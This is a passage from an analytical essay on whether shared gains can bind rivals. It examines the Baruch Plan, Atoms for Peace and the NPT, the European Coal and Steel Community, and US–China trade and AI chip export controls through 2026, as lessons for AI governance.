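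The American government was also reluctant. According to OSTI, the United States was demobilising its army, feared the Soviet troops in Europe, and would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls. It tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the negotiations. In August, Truman signed a law that ended the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. The historian Barton Bernstein concluded in *The Quest for Security* (1974) that neither country was willing to take the risks the other required. That seems a better explanation than either the veto or Stalin alone. A different timetable might have exposed Stalin's intentions more clearly, but it is hard to find one that both governments would have accepted.

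### Whether larger benefits would have changed the result

In 1947, the benefits on offer did not yet exist. Gromyko pointed out in his February speech that people had so far used atomic energy only to produce weapons. The first nuclear power station to supply a grid, a small Soviet one at Obninsk, opened in 1954. Perhaps Stalin would have been more interested if atomic power had been likely to make his country several times richer.

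Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Authority would bring the Soviet Union peaceful benefits worth 10, but that the Soviet Union could get benefits worth 8 by building its own reactors. The plan would then add only 2. Suppose also that being without a bomb while the United States kept its own would be a loss of 100 for the Soviet Union.

| Chance that the United States keeps its bombs | Expected loss | Growth in benefits needed to make up for it |
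|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 5 times |
| 50% | 50 | 25 times |
| 90% | 90 | 45 times |

A large enough expansion can therefore overcome even strong distrust, as Drexler hopes. But in the example, the harm from being left without a bomb does not grow with the benefits, and in 1946 it probably would have. Half of all atomic power was to come from international plants, so a Soviet economy that relied on atomic power would have depended on a body Moscow could not control. The more valuable the power, the more damage that body could have done by withholding it. Larger benefits would also have made a national reactor programme more attractive, and such a programme could also have produced plutonium.

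*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* finds that AI researchers mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a cautionary tale. But some take up the consultants' idea of international control, and others value radical proposals because they widen the range of policies people will consider.

### Atoms for Peace

By 1953, the Soviet Union had the bomb, and both it and the United States had tested thermonuclear devices. That December, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly, President Eisenhower proposed a much smaller step than the Baruch Plan. Countries with fissile material would each give some to an international agency, which would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity, especially in places short of power. Neither side would first have to disarm or accept inspection of its weapons plants. Eisenhower presented this as an advantage, because the two sides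 could begin without settling the dispute over inspection and disarmament that had blocked that plan.

Eisenhower saw an advantage that he left out of his Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953. Two days after the speech, he wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. For example, if the Americans had 1,000 units and the Soviets 100 (invented figures), gifts of 150 and 50 would leave 850 and 50. The Americans would have given three times as much, but their lead would have grown from 10 to 1 to 17 to 1. A generous offer could therefore satisfy a government that cared a great deal about relative gains, but it could also give the rival a good reason to refuse.

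Soviet officials raised a different objection in 1954, pointing out that power reactors produce material for bombs, so spreading reactors would make weapons easier to build. They joined the negotiations anyway, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Under its statute, the agency was to spread the benefits of atomic energy and check that countries did not use its help for military purposes.

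The agency never became the fuel bank that Eisenhower described. David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) records that the United States offered it 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and the Soviet Union 50, but most countries preferred to deal directly with a supplier. The United States signed agreements with dozens of governments, providing research reactors, fuel and training if they promised to use them peacefully and allowed inspections. The Soviet Union helped its allies. Each power used nuclear aid to win friends, and their rivalry probably made both more generous.

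The IAEA later took over many of the inspections. Its inspectors visit plants that countries own and run themselves, an arrangement the American consultants had considered hopeless. This is closer to the Soviet proposal of 1947 than to the Baruch Plan.

### The Article IV bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970, turned these exchanges into a general rule. Members that had not tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promise never to acquire one, and accept IAEA inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and commits all members that can share equipment, materials and knowledge to do so. Article V also promised them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers hoped to use for digging canals. In Article VI, the nuclear powers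 agreed to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

Some of the countries giving up nuclear weapons worried that their commercial rivals would gain more than they did. West German industry feared that inspectors would reveal its secrets and add to its costs, while American competitors escaped inspection. In 1967, President Johnson offered to open civilian American nuclear plants to IAEA inspection as well. The offer did little to control American weapons, but it reduced the commercial disadvantage, which helped make the Non-Proliferation Treaty acceptable.

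The bargain was easier to reach than Baruch's. Most of the countries receiving help had no bomb programme to abandon and could not have built reactors as quickly by themselves, so the help was worth more to them than it would have been to Stalin. They also needed a continuing supply of fuel and spare parts, which suppliers could cut off to punish cheating. The nuclear powers surrendered no weapons, and their promise to disarm had no timetable. This was the same commitment problem as in 1946, but the weaker countries signed anyway. Many other members have complained ever since that the nuclear powers did not keep their promise.

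The two superpowers also had a common interest in limiting the number of countries with nuclear weapons. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) interprets the treaty as a deal in which each superpower restrained its own allies and clients because the other did the same. Snidal's argument about relative gains predicts this kind of agreement, since both superpowers could gain relative to everyone else. The treaty slowed the spread of weapons to other countries but did not stop the arms race between the superpowers, whose combined arsenals kept growing until the 1980s.

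It is hard to say how much the promised benefits contributed. Many members had never wanted a bomb, and allies such as West Germany and Japan had American protection that building one could have put at risk. Suppliers also had motives besides rewarding countries for accepting the treaty. In *Atomic Assistance* (2012), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann finds that they often used civilian nuclear aid to strengthen allies and build ties with the enemies of their enemies. India, for example, received help from Canada and the United States but never joined the NPT.

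### How sharing can spread weapons

India's case also lent some support to the Soviet warning of 1954. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, the United States supplied heavy water to run it, and India promised both countries that it would use them peacefully. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor. It called the test a peaceful explosion, which let it claim to have kept its promise.

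Fuhrmann argued in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that India was part of a wider pattern. He studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. Even training scientists and supplying ordinary reactors seemed to raise the risk, because a government that already has engineers and facilities can expect a bomb to cost less.

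Governments that already want a bomb have a reason to seek civilian help, and statistical controls for threats and wealth only partly correct for this, since nobody can measure secret intentions. Matthew Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb* (2009), emphasises a narrower group of transfers, such as weapon designs, bomb-grade material, and plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. If he is right, suppliers can safely share a good deal as long as they withhold these. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that the IAEA's own aid was linked to weapons programmes when it related to the nuclear fuel cycle. This fits Kroenig's view fairly well, but it also means that the agency responsible for preventing military use may sometimes have assisted it.

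In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller challenges the broader claim. He accepts that civilian nuclear power makes a country more able to build a bomb, but argues that it also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. A government that depends on imported fuel for its electricity will think carefully before cheating. Japan and South Korea have large nuclear industries but no nuclear weapons, although American protection may explain their restraint just as well.

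Much of the disagreement is about what suppliers can still do after a transfer. They can stop sending fuel, but they cannot take back training or designs. After India's test, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightened their rules on enrichment and plutonium separation, the technologies most directly useful for making a bomb. Many developing countries objected that this broke the promise in Article IV.

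## The pooling of French and German coal and steel

France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945. In 1951, they agreed to put their coal and steel industries under the common rules of the European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC), and war between them has never seemed likely since. The ECSC is therefore the strongest historical case for binding former enemies through shared gains. Unlike the Baruch Plan, it came into force, and it covered industries that enriched the two countries and supplied their armies.

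### What France feared

France first tried to keep Germany weak. In 1946, the wartime Allies limited German steel production to 7.5 million tonnes a year. French planners hoped to use coal from the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, to build up their own steel industry and take over German markets. But the United States did not want to keep supporting an idle Germany, and the limit rose to 11 million tonnes in 1947.

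Jean Monnet, who ran France's planning office, predicted in *Discussion paper by Jean Monnet (3 May 1950)* that France would refuse Germany's request to produce 14 million tonnes of steel, then give in when the Americans insisted. French steelmakers already could not match German prices, partly because German coke, the fuel for their blast furnaces, cost 46% more in Lorraine than in the Ruhr. Monnet expected France to protect its industry with tariffs and revive pre-war cartels, while Germany sought markets and then political agreements in the east.

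Much of the French concern was about an absolute loss, since French firms would lose customers. But steel was also used to make tanks, guns and warships, so a German lead in heavy industry could become a military lead. A cap on German output addressed both worries, but only as long as the Americans were willing to enforce it.

### The Schuman Declaration

Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, announced Monnet's alternative on 9 May 1950. His statement, reproduced in the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950*, proposed putting all French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority, in an organisation that other European countries could join. The Authority's decisions would bind member countries, which would all get coal and steel on the same terms. Schuman said the plan would make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially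 impossible".

That was an exaggeration, because the mines and mills would stay where they were, under their existing owners, and a government determined to go to war could still seize them. The plan could realistically make it harder to prepare for war unnoticed and more expensive to break with the other side.

The plan attracted West Germany because it offered equal status. The country was only a year old, had no army, and could not negotiate over coal and steel without Allied permission. Its former enemies dominated the International Authority for the Ruhr, which decided how much of the region's coal and steel was exported. The declaration left these controls in place for the time being, but Monnet told the German negotiators that France would press to end the Ruhr Authority if they accepted the plan. The British Foreign Office (1951) recommended abolishing both the Authority and the limits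 on German steel as soon as practicable after the new treaty took effect.

This order of steps avoided much of the commitment problem that had defeated the atomic proposals. France kept its old safeguards until the new ones were working, and Germany had no bomb or army to give up first.

Dean Acheson, by then US Secretary of State, initially withheld approval. He suspected a cartel and recalled earlier French attempts to control the Ruhr's industry (Acheson, 1950). Two days later, in *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan*, Acheson (1950) passed on an embassy report of talks with Monnet's group. The French planners expected Lorraine's steel industry to come out ahead once competition was equal, though they thought German steel could still grow. They also thought France might have to close as much as 20% of its coal capacity. So France was accepting losses in coal,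 but it hoped to improve its position in steel, which mattered most for arms.

### How the Community worked

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty in April 1951. The High Authority had nine members, no more than two from any one country, who decided by majority and could not take instructions from governments. A council of national ministers, which the Dutch had demanded, had to agree to the most important measures, and a court settled disputes. The main powers below come from CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951).

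| Subject | What the treaty provided |
|---|---|
| Trade | No customs duties, quotas, subsidies or discrimination between buyers in different member countries |
| Money | A levy on coal and steel production, limited to 1% of its value unless two-thirds of the council agreed to more |
| Information | The High Authority could demand data from firms, check it and fine those that lied |
| Investment | Firms could have to submit their plans in advance; the High Authority could bar outside finance for projects that relied on forbidden subsidies |
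| Prices | Firms had to publish them |
| Slumps and shortages | Production quotas in a slump, if the council agreed; rationing in a serious shortage |

A firm that withheld its figures for a whole year risked losing up to 6% of its annual turnover. The High Authority had to protect trade secrets, including individual firms' costs, but it published other useful data. French officials could therefore follow the growth of German industry without learning each German firm's trade secrets. This was an early form of what Drexler calls structured transparency. The rule on investment plans was potentially even more useful, because a large steelworks takes years to build, so its plans would give warning long before it produced anything.

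The same rules applied to French firms. That made the arrangement much easier for Germans to accept than the Ruhr Authority, which had inspected only German firms.

The treaty also allowed for payments to those who stood to lose. The levy helped retrain miners and steelworkers who lost their jobs to modernisation. Between 1953 and 1958, Belgium's struggling coal mines received about $45 million, mainly from the Netherlands and West Germany. Like the side payments in Grieco's examples, this money kept a weaker partner in an agreement that would otherwise have hurt it.

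The common market opened in stages in 1953. PACE's *Establishment of the common market for steel* records that the members had almost no import duties on coal, iron ore or scrap, but did have duties and quotas on steel, which they abolished that May.

### Germany grew anyway

In *Changes in the Structure of Coal and Steel Industries under the ECSC*, the economist Eline Poelmans examined whether the Community kept West Germany "small". The table gives each country's share of the six members' steel production.

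| Year | West Germany | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 44.4% | 26.0% | 8.4% |
| 1957 | 46.8% | 23.6% | 11.4% |
| 1961 | 45.8% | 24.0% | 12.4% |
| 1967 | 40.8% | 21.9% | 17.7% |

Total production rose from 28 million tonnes in 1949 to 60 million in 1957 and 107 million in 1969. These figures imply that West Germany, including the Saar, which had just rejoined it, produced about 28 million tonnes in 1957. That was twice the amount that had alarmed Monnet, and twice what France produced. West Germany lost share in the 1960s, but to Italy rather than France.

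German firms also merged again after the Allies had broken them up. Poelmans counts 63 combinations in West German coal and steel between 1952 and 1967. Even so, the largest group in 1969, Thyssen, made 11% of the Community's steel, whereas before the war a single German group had made almost 24% of the same countries' steel.

France thus gained a great deal in absolute terms but lost ground to its old enemy, and it stayed in the Community. Trade probably made this relative loss easier to accept. French steel deliveries to southern Germany, which the two governments had agreed on during the negotiations, rose from 243,000 tonnes in 1952 to 855,000 in 1954.

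It is much less clear that the Community caused the growth. Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, call it "mainly a paper tiger". Governments kept subsidising their industries and France controlled its steel prices, in breach of the treaty. In 1954, the High Authority admitted that most firms were ignoring its rules on published prices. It tried to allow them a margin of 2.5%, but the court struck this down. When coal prices collapsed at the end of the decade, France, West Germany and Italy refused to let the Authority take charge. Even access to Ruhr coke, France's main economic aim, mattered less than expected, because cheap American coal became available.

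Alter and Steinberg still think the Community reassured Germany's neighbours. They quote the historian John Gillingham, who thought the Community had little economic effect but credited the Schuman Plan with ending the contest to dominate European heavy industry. It seems odd that such widely ignored rules could have reassured anyone. The treaty may have mattered mostly as a sign of what both governments wanted, or France may have had other reasons to feel safe.

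### The protector and the common enemy

By 1950, the United States had promised to defend France under the North Atlantic Treaty, and American, British and French troops were stationed in West Germany. If Germany had cheated, France would have had the strongest power in the world on its side against a disarmed and occupied country. As in the stag hunt, a state needs much less trust in its partner when being cheated would do it little harm. An outside guarantor can reduce that harm without changing the gains from cooperation.

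The Soviet Union gave France and Germany a reason to settle. Creswell and Trachtenberg (2003), in *France and the German Question, 1945–1955*, argue that French leaders worried about Soviet power from 1945 onwards and were privately more willing to rebuild western Germany than they could admit, because the powerful French Communist Party would have fought any openly anti-Soviet policy. Half of Germany, dependent on the West for protection, was no great threat, and harsh treatment might have pushed it towards Moscow.

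If they are right, the danger from Germany had shrunk before Schuman spoke, and the Community was partly a result of that. But Monnet's paper suggests that some fear remained. He wrote it for ministers rather than the public, and in it he warned that the French were "suddenly rediscovering Germany and war".

American aid also encouraged cooperation, but it did not determine what form that cooperation took. Marshall aid, the American programme for European recovery, required its recipients to work together, and the United States backed the coal and steel plan once its doubts had eased. The Office of the Historian's *Efforts by the United States to assure the completion and ratification* collects diplomatic records of that support from 1951. Monnet later said that there would have been no treaty without the United States, but in 1950 he had complained that two years of talks in the organisations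 set up to unite Western Europe had achieved very little.

Britain received more Marshall aid than any other country, belonged to the same alliance as France and faced the same Soviet Union, but it refused to join the pool. It produced about 16 million tonnes of steel a year and sent only 5% of its steel exports to Western Europe, and its government had just nationalised the coal mines. An American guarantee and a common enemy may have made pooling safe for Britain, but they were not enough reason for it to join.

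### Milward's explanation

Britain's refusal fits the economic historian Alan Milward's view that European governments gave up some control over their economies when doing so served national interests. In *The European Rescue of the Nation-State*, he argued that post-war governments depended on voters who wanted jobs, growth and welfare, and shared sovereignty to provide them. He considered containing Germany a secondary aim, which they could have achieved in other ways. The Schuman Plan secured the Ruhr coal that France needed for its reconstruction.

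Perry Anderson, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, objected that France wanted to contain Germany well before its officials agreed that economic integration would bring economic gains. He also pointed out that a customs union does not need a supranational executive or a court that can overrule national laws.

The second objection is stronger. If France had wanted only coke and customers, an ordinary trade agreement would have been simpler and would have met less resistance from the French steel industry, which attacked the plan after Monnet failed to consult it. But French officials had seen the restrictions imposed on Germany after 1919 break down, and those imposed after 1945 were also breaking down. They wanted an authority that would outlast changes of government. Milward explains convincingly why coal and steel were worth sharing, but fear of Germany better explains why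 France wanted such a strong body to oversee them.

### The army that France rejected

In 1950, one of Monnet's colleagues told the American embassy that the coal and steel plan would remove French fear of German aggression, and with it any reason to oppose German rearmament. This prediction was soon tested. The Korean War began that June, and the United States pressed for German troops to help defend Western Europe. In October, the French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army that would include them. The six members of the Coal and Steel Community signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952.

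On 30 August 1954, the French National Assembly defeated the European Defence Community (EDC) treaty by voting 319 to 264 to postpone debate on it. CVCE's *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty* records that the prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, had failed to persuade the other members to make the treaty less supranational.

The historian Emmanuel Mourlon-Druol gives three reasons for the defeat. Stalin's death and the end of the Korean War had made a Soviet attack seem less likely. Elections had strengthened the Gaullists and Communists, who opposed the treaty. Germany had also negotiated away the clauses that discriminated against it, so the army no longer gave France the advantages Pleven had intended. Some opponents objected to any German rearmament, while others feared German domination or the loss of French control over defence.

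A few months later, the same assembly accepted a West German army inside NATO. Mourlon-Druol finds this ironic, since Germany gained more than it would have under the treaty France had rejected. But the new arrangement gave France things that the European army would not have. France kept its own forces, Britain promised to keep troops on the continent, and West Germany agreed not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

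The episode suggests that economic pooling had not removed French fears of Germany. France was willing to share control of the materials for weapons, where cheating would take years to become dangerous, but not to merge the army it might need if Germany cheated. When Germany rearmed anyway, France relied on powerful allies to make the rearmament safe.

### What two great powers could copy

Two rival great powers, such as the United States and China, could copy many of the treaty's mechanisms. They could apply the same rules to both sides, give a joint body confidential access to data, require early notice of large investments and compensate industries that lost out. They could also keep existing restrictions, such as export controls, until the new rules were working.

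They could not reproduce the circumstances. No stronger state could protect either of them from the other, and neither is an occupied country that would accept limits in order to recover its sovereignty. They also have no common enemy comparable to the Soviet Union. A shared fear of losing control of AI might partly replace one, but the vote of 1954 suggests that cooperation based on fear can weaken once the danger seems to recede.

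France could tolerate weak enforcement because a broken rule on steel prices would not have left it defenceless. Two great powers without a guarantor would have less room for error, so they would need stricter inspection than the Coal and Steel Community achieved. They would also have to agree to it while trusting each other less.

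## Trade and chip controls between the United States and China

The United States and China traded with each other without the joint authority, common inspectors or stronger protector that France and Germany had relied on. Both grew richer, China much richer, yet by late 2026 each government was withholding goods that the other badly wanted.

### What supporters expected

From 1980, the United States charged its normal tariffs on Chinese goods, but the president had to renew the arrangement every year and Congress could overturn the decision. In 1999, the two governments agreed on terms for China to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), and President Clinton asked Congress to make normal trade relations permanent. In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, Clinton (2000) called the agreement "the equivalent of a one-way street", promising that many Chinese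 tariffs would fall by half or more within five years while the United States only had to keep its market as open as it already was.

Clinton promoted a shared gain partly by telling Americans that China was making all the concessions. That was misleading because a country usually benefits from opening its own market, and China was also getting secure access to the world's largest consumer economy.

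He expected political benefits too. As people left state companies, the government would have fewer ways to control them, and they would demand a greater say. He joked that trying to control the internet was like trying "to nail Jell-O to the wall". He admitted that membership guaranteed nothing, but thought a weak and chaotic China would also be dangerous. In *USTR Barshefsky West Point Speech on China Trade, Security*, his trade representative, Barshefsky, warned that a refusal would be "a very dark statement" about the chances of a stable relationship. Congress approved the change, and China joined the WTO in December 2001.

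### What each country gained

The table uses trade figures from the US Census Bureau and output figures from the World Bank, in current dollars.

| | 2001 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| American goods imports from China | $102 billion | $536 billion |
| American goods exports to China | $19 billion | $154 billion |
| American output | $10.6 trillion | About $26 trillion |
| Chinese output | $1.3 trillion | About $18 trillion |
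| Chinese output as a share of American | 13% | About 70% |

Trade with the United States explains only part of China's growth, which also came from its own reforms, heavy investment and the movement of workers out of farming. But the trade relationship left both countries better off, and over the same period the American economy went from eight times the size of China's to less than one and a half times.

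Economists disagree about how much the United States gained. Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager's *What Are the Price Effects of Trade?* (2019) found that competition from China also made American producers cut their prices, and estimated that consumers gained about $400,000 for every job the trade displaced. *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics* (2019), by Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro, put the overall American gain at only about 0.2%. Even if the larger estimate is right, most people gained through slightly cheaper furniture, clothes and electronics, and few voters would have connected those prices to a trade law.

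### The China shock

The losses from trade with China were much easier to see than the gains. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local labour markets where firms made the goods China was exporting with those where they did not, and attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition. Daron Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues later put the total loss at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses. Caliendo and colleagues modelled the whole economy over a shorter period and estimated a loss of about 550,000 manufacturing jobs.

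Either number is small in an economy with well over 100 million workers, but the losses fell heavily on particular towns. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found in 2021 that many of these towns had not recovered by 2019. Government payments replaced only a small part of the lost income. The winners mostly did not compensate the losers, though they could easily have afforded to. The European coal and steel levy, by contrast, did compensate some miners.

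Competition from Chinese imports affected American politics. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi estimated that if it had grown half as fast, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 and Donald Trump would have lost. Such estimates are not very reliable, because they hold everything else about an election constant. Still, politicians of both parties concluded that defending trade with China lost votes. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution*, Sullivan (2024) described three decades of strong overall growth but a squeezed middle class and a weaker industrial base. Gains from AI could meet the same resistance if they made the country richer but put many voters out of work.

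### As large a lead as possible

Job losses help explain the tariffs that Trump imposed on Chinese goods from 2018. American officials imposed the chip controls, by contrast, because they worried about what a competitor could do with the technology, as they had with Japanese aircraft in the 1980s.

For years, American export policy had aimed to keep competitors a couple of generations behind. On 16 September 2022, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan rejected this "sliding scale" for technologies such as advanced chips, saying the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022). The old policy had let China buy better chips as American chips improved, whereas the new one treated China's progress itself as a problem. Grieco's defensive states, which fear only falling behind, would have had no reason to make this change.

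Sullivan justified the change by saying that these chips were important to many other technologies, including military ones. He also cited that year's controls on Russia, which had forced it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could impose costs on an adversary as well as prevent harm. A Chinese official reading the speech could reasonably have concluded that the United States wanted to hold China back.

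Three weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of machines for making advanced chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, produced slightly weaker versions that met the limits. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted those versions too, to slow China's military modernisation. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the controls to high-speed memory and more chipmaking equipment.

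### China's control of rare metals

China replied the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. In April 2025, during a tariff war with Trump, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply.

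In October 2025, China added five more rare earths to its export controls and claimed authority over foreign products containing Chinese material. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the United States had long used the same method with chips.

Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, but within three weeks he and President Xi Jinping had met in South Korea and agreed on a truce. China paused its October controls for a year, and the United States suspended one of its own new rules for almost exactly the same period (Federal Register, 2025). That rule had extended American restrictions to companies owned by firms already on US control lists.

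### From the H20 to the H200

American policy on selling chips to China changed several times in 2025. In April, the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits. It allowed them again in July, and in August arranged to take 15% of the revenue. By then, Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the measure in American rules, but not of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

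BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set conditions in January for selling advanced chips to China. An exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay any American order, and it may ship to China no more than half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers in the United States. BIS wrote that the conditions should keep China's advanced computing from exceeding America's. This is close to a relative-gains condition written into law, since China may gain chips only if America gains more. The condition is loose because it doesn't count the chips China makes for itself.

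In some ways, the January policy returned to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected. But few of the chips reached China. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter ending in October. Beijing then restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s piled up in Hong Kong. In November, Nvidia announced without explanation that it had stopped shipping them.

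Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, which let them train AI models without importing the chips. A US rule filed on 16 November requires a licence for chips used in this way. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule's stated aim is to hinder companies from China and other embargoed countries in training advanced models. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

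Unusually, BIS issued the rule but announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it (BIS, 2026). Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes an administration divided over selling chips abroad. It is therefore risky to treat the United States as a single player with a fixed concern for relative gains.

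### The rules in early December 2026

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the new American rule in detail. The rule's threshold for rented computing is an aggregate "total processing performance" of 12 million, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 750 H200s reach that threshold, far fewer than a leading AI company uses. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and the state-run Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) report short extensions of China's earlier pauses on its controls.

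| Goods or service | Rule |
|---|---|
| H200s and weaker AI chips for China | BIS decides case by case, subject to the volume limit and independent testing; Beijing also restricts imports |
| More powerful AI chips for China | BIS normally refuses |
| AI chips for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere | Licence required; BIS normally refuses |
| AI chips in data centres anywhere that serve Chinese companies | Licence required above the threshold; existing providers have 90 days to obtain one |
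| AI chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence required, with an exception for American-owned customers |
| Seven rare earths controlled since April 2025 | China licenses exports case by case |
| Five more rare earths, related technology and some battery materials | China has paused the controls until 10 January 2027 |
| Gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | China has suspended its ban until 27 January 2027, except for military use |

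The November rule also formally repealed most of a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had designed in its last days and the Trump administration had never enforced.

### Selling or denying

Americans who want to sell chips to China and those who want to withhold them mostly agree that the United States should stay ahead in AI, but they disagree about which policy would achieve that.

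Supporters of selling American chips to China point first to revenue. China accounted for about $17 billion, or 13%, of Nvidia's sales in the year to January 2025, money that could help pay for the next generation of chips. Supporters also want Chinese developers to depend on American products. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said in 2025 that the aim was to get them "addicted". They argue that a ban gives the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected market in which to improve. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, calling surrender of the Chinese market "a disservice to our country".

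Supporters of chip controls reply that Chinese AI companies lack computing power more than anything else. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip ban rather than money. In an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan argued that China has "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms", so its companies' advances also help its armed forces. The same chip can train a shopping assistant or software for drones, and an exporter cannot tell which it will be used for.

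Both sides can be right about different periods. Suppose the United States has a constant 100 units of computing power, China has 20, and the United States is considering selling China another 20.

| | China's computing power now | China's computing power in several years |
|---|---|---|
| America sells | 40 | 50, of which it made 30 |
| America refuses | 20 | 60, all of which it made |

Refusing to sell chips to China gives the United States a larger lead now but a smaller one later than selling would. Someone who expects AI to give one side a decisive strategic advantage within two or three years should refuse, while someone who expects a long commercial contest might sell.

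The last column assumes that buying American chips would make China build fewer of its own. Beijing's decision to hold up the H200s suggests instead that it will support its own chipmakers whatever America offers. If China would make 60 units either way, American sales would bring its total to 80. The argument from dependence therefore looks weaker than it did in January, although Chinese companies still want the chips and Beijing could change its mind.

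Neither argument gives much weight to the medicines, energy or other goods the two countries could create with more computing power between them. The only absolute gain that matters much in the dispute is Nvidia's revenue, which its defenders value largely because it would help keep America ahead.

### Did trade fail?

Goods trade between the two countries reached a record of about $690 billion in 2022, the year the chip controls began, so large gains from trade did not prevent rivalry. Clinton's political forecast was also wrong, because the Chinese government learned to control the internet and the economy grew without giving people much more say. Trade also helped pay for China's military growth, and its size alarmed Washington sooner as a result.

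It is harder to conclude that the United States would have been better off refusing to trade with China. A poorer China might have had a weaker army but more grievances and less to lose. The United States also could not have kept China poor on its own, since other countries would have continued to trade with it.

By the time rivalry hardened, trade with the United States also mattered much less to China's economy than it once had, although total trade between the two countries was near its peak. China's exports to the United States were equivalent to about 9% of its output in 2007 but little more than 2% in 2024.

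### Truces based on mutual damage

There is better evidence that trade moderated the rivalry. In 2025, the two governments pulled back twice, first from tariffs of more than 100% and then from the October controls. In November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the new chip rule, but about a week after the rule appeared, the ministry extended its suspension of the ban on gallium and the other metals. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that both leaders seemed anxious to avoid a confrontation that would damage their economies. Sullivan told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the Biden administration had taken a similar approach, competing hard while managing the competition to prevent conflict.

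The size of the gains from trade explains this restraint poorly. The United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, according to the US Geological Survey, less than one two-thousandth of what it spent on Chinese goods. Yet China's threat to withhold rare earths changed American policy more than hundreds of billions of dollars of ordinary trade did. Americans could buy shoes from other countries, but their carmakers and arms manufacturers had no other supplier of some magnets.

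This restraint may not last, because each threat to cut off supplies encourages the other side to find a substitute. The United States is paying for new rare-earth mines and magnet factories, and China is paying for chip plants. If both succeed, each will have less to fear from a break in trade.

The truce is also narrow and short. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that in September China was meeting its promise to buy soybeans but was behind on other farm goods, while American officials complained about deliveries of rare earths. The governments extended the agreement by only two months, to January 2027. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a $30 billion framework for cutting tariffs and a new Board of Trade, but no settlement over chips. The two countries have also agreed to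 talk about the dangers of AI, but trade has not so far led either to share the technology it considers decisive.

Trade also does not fully explain the absence of war between the two countries. Both have nuclear weapons, which would have made them cautious even without trade.

### Expected trade

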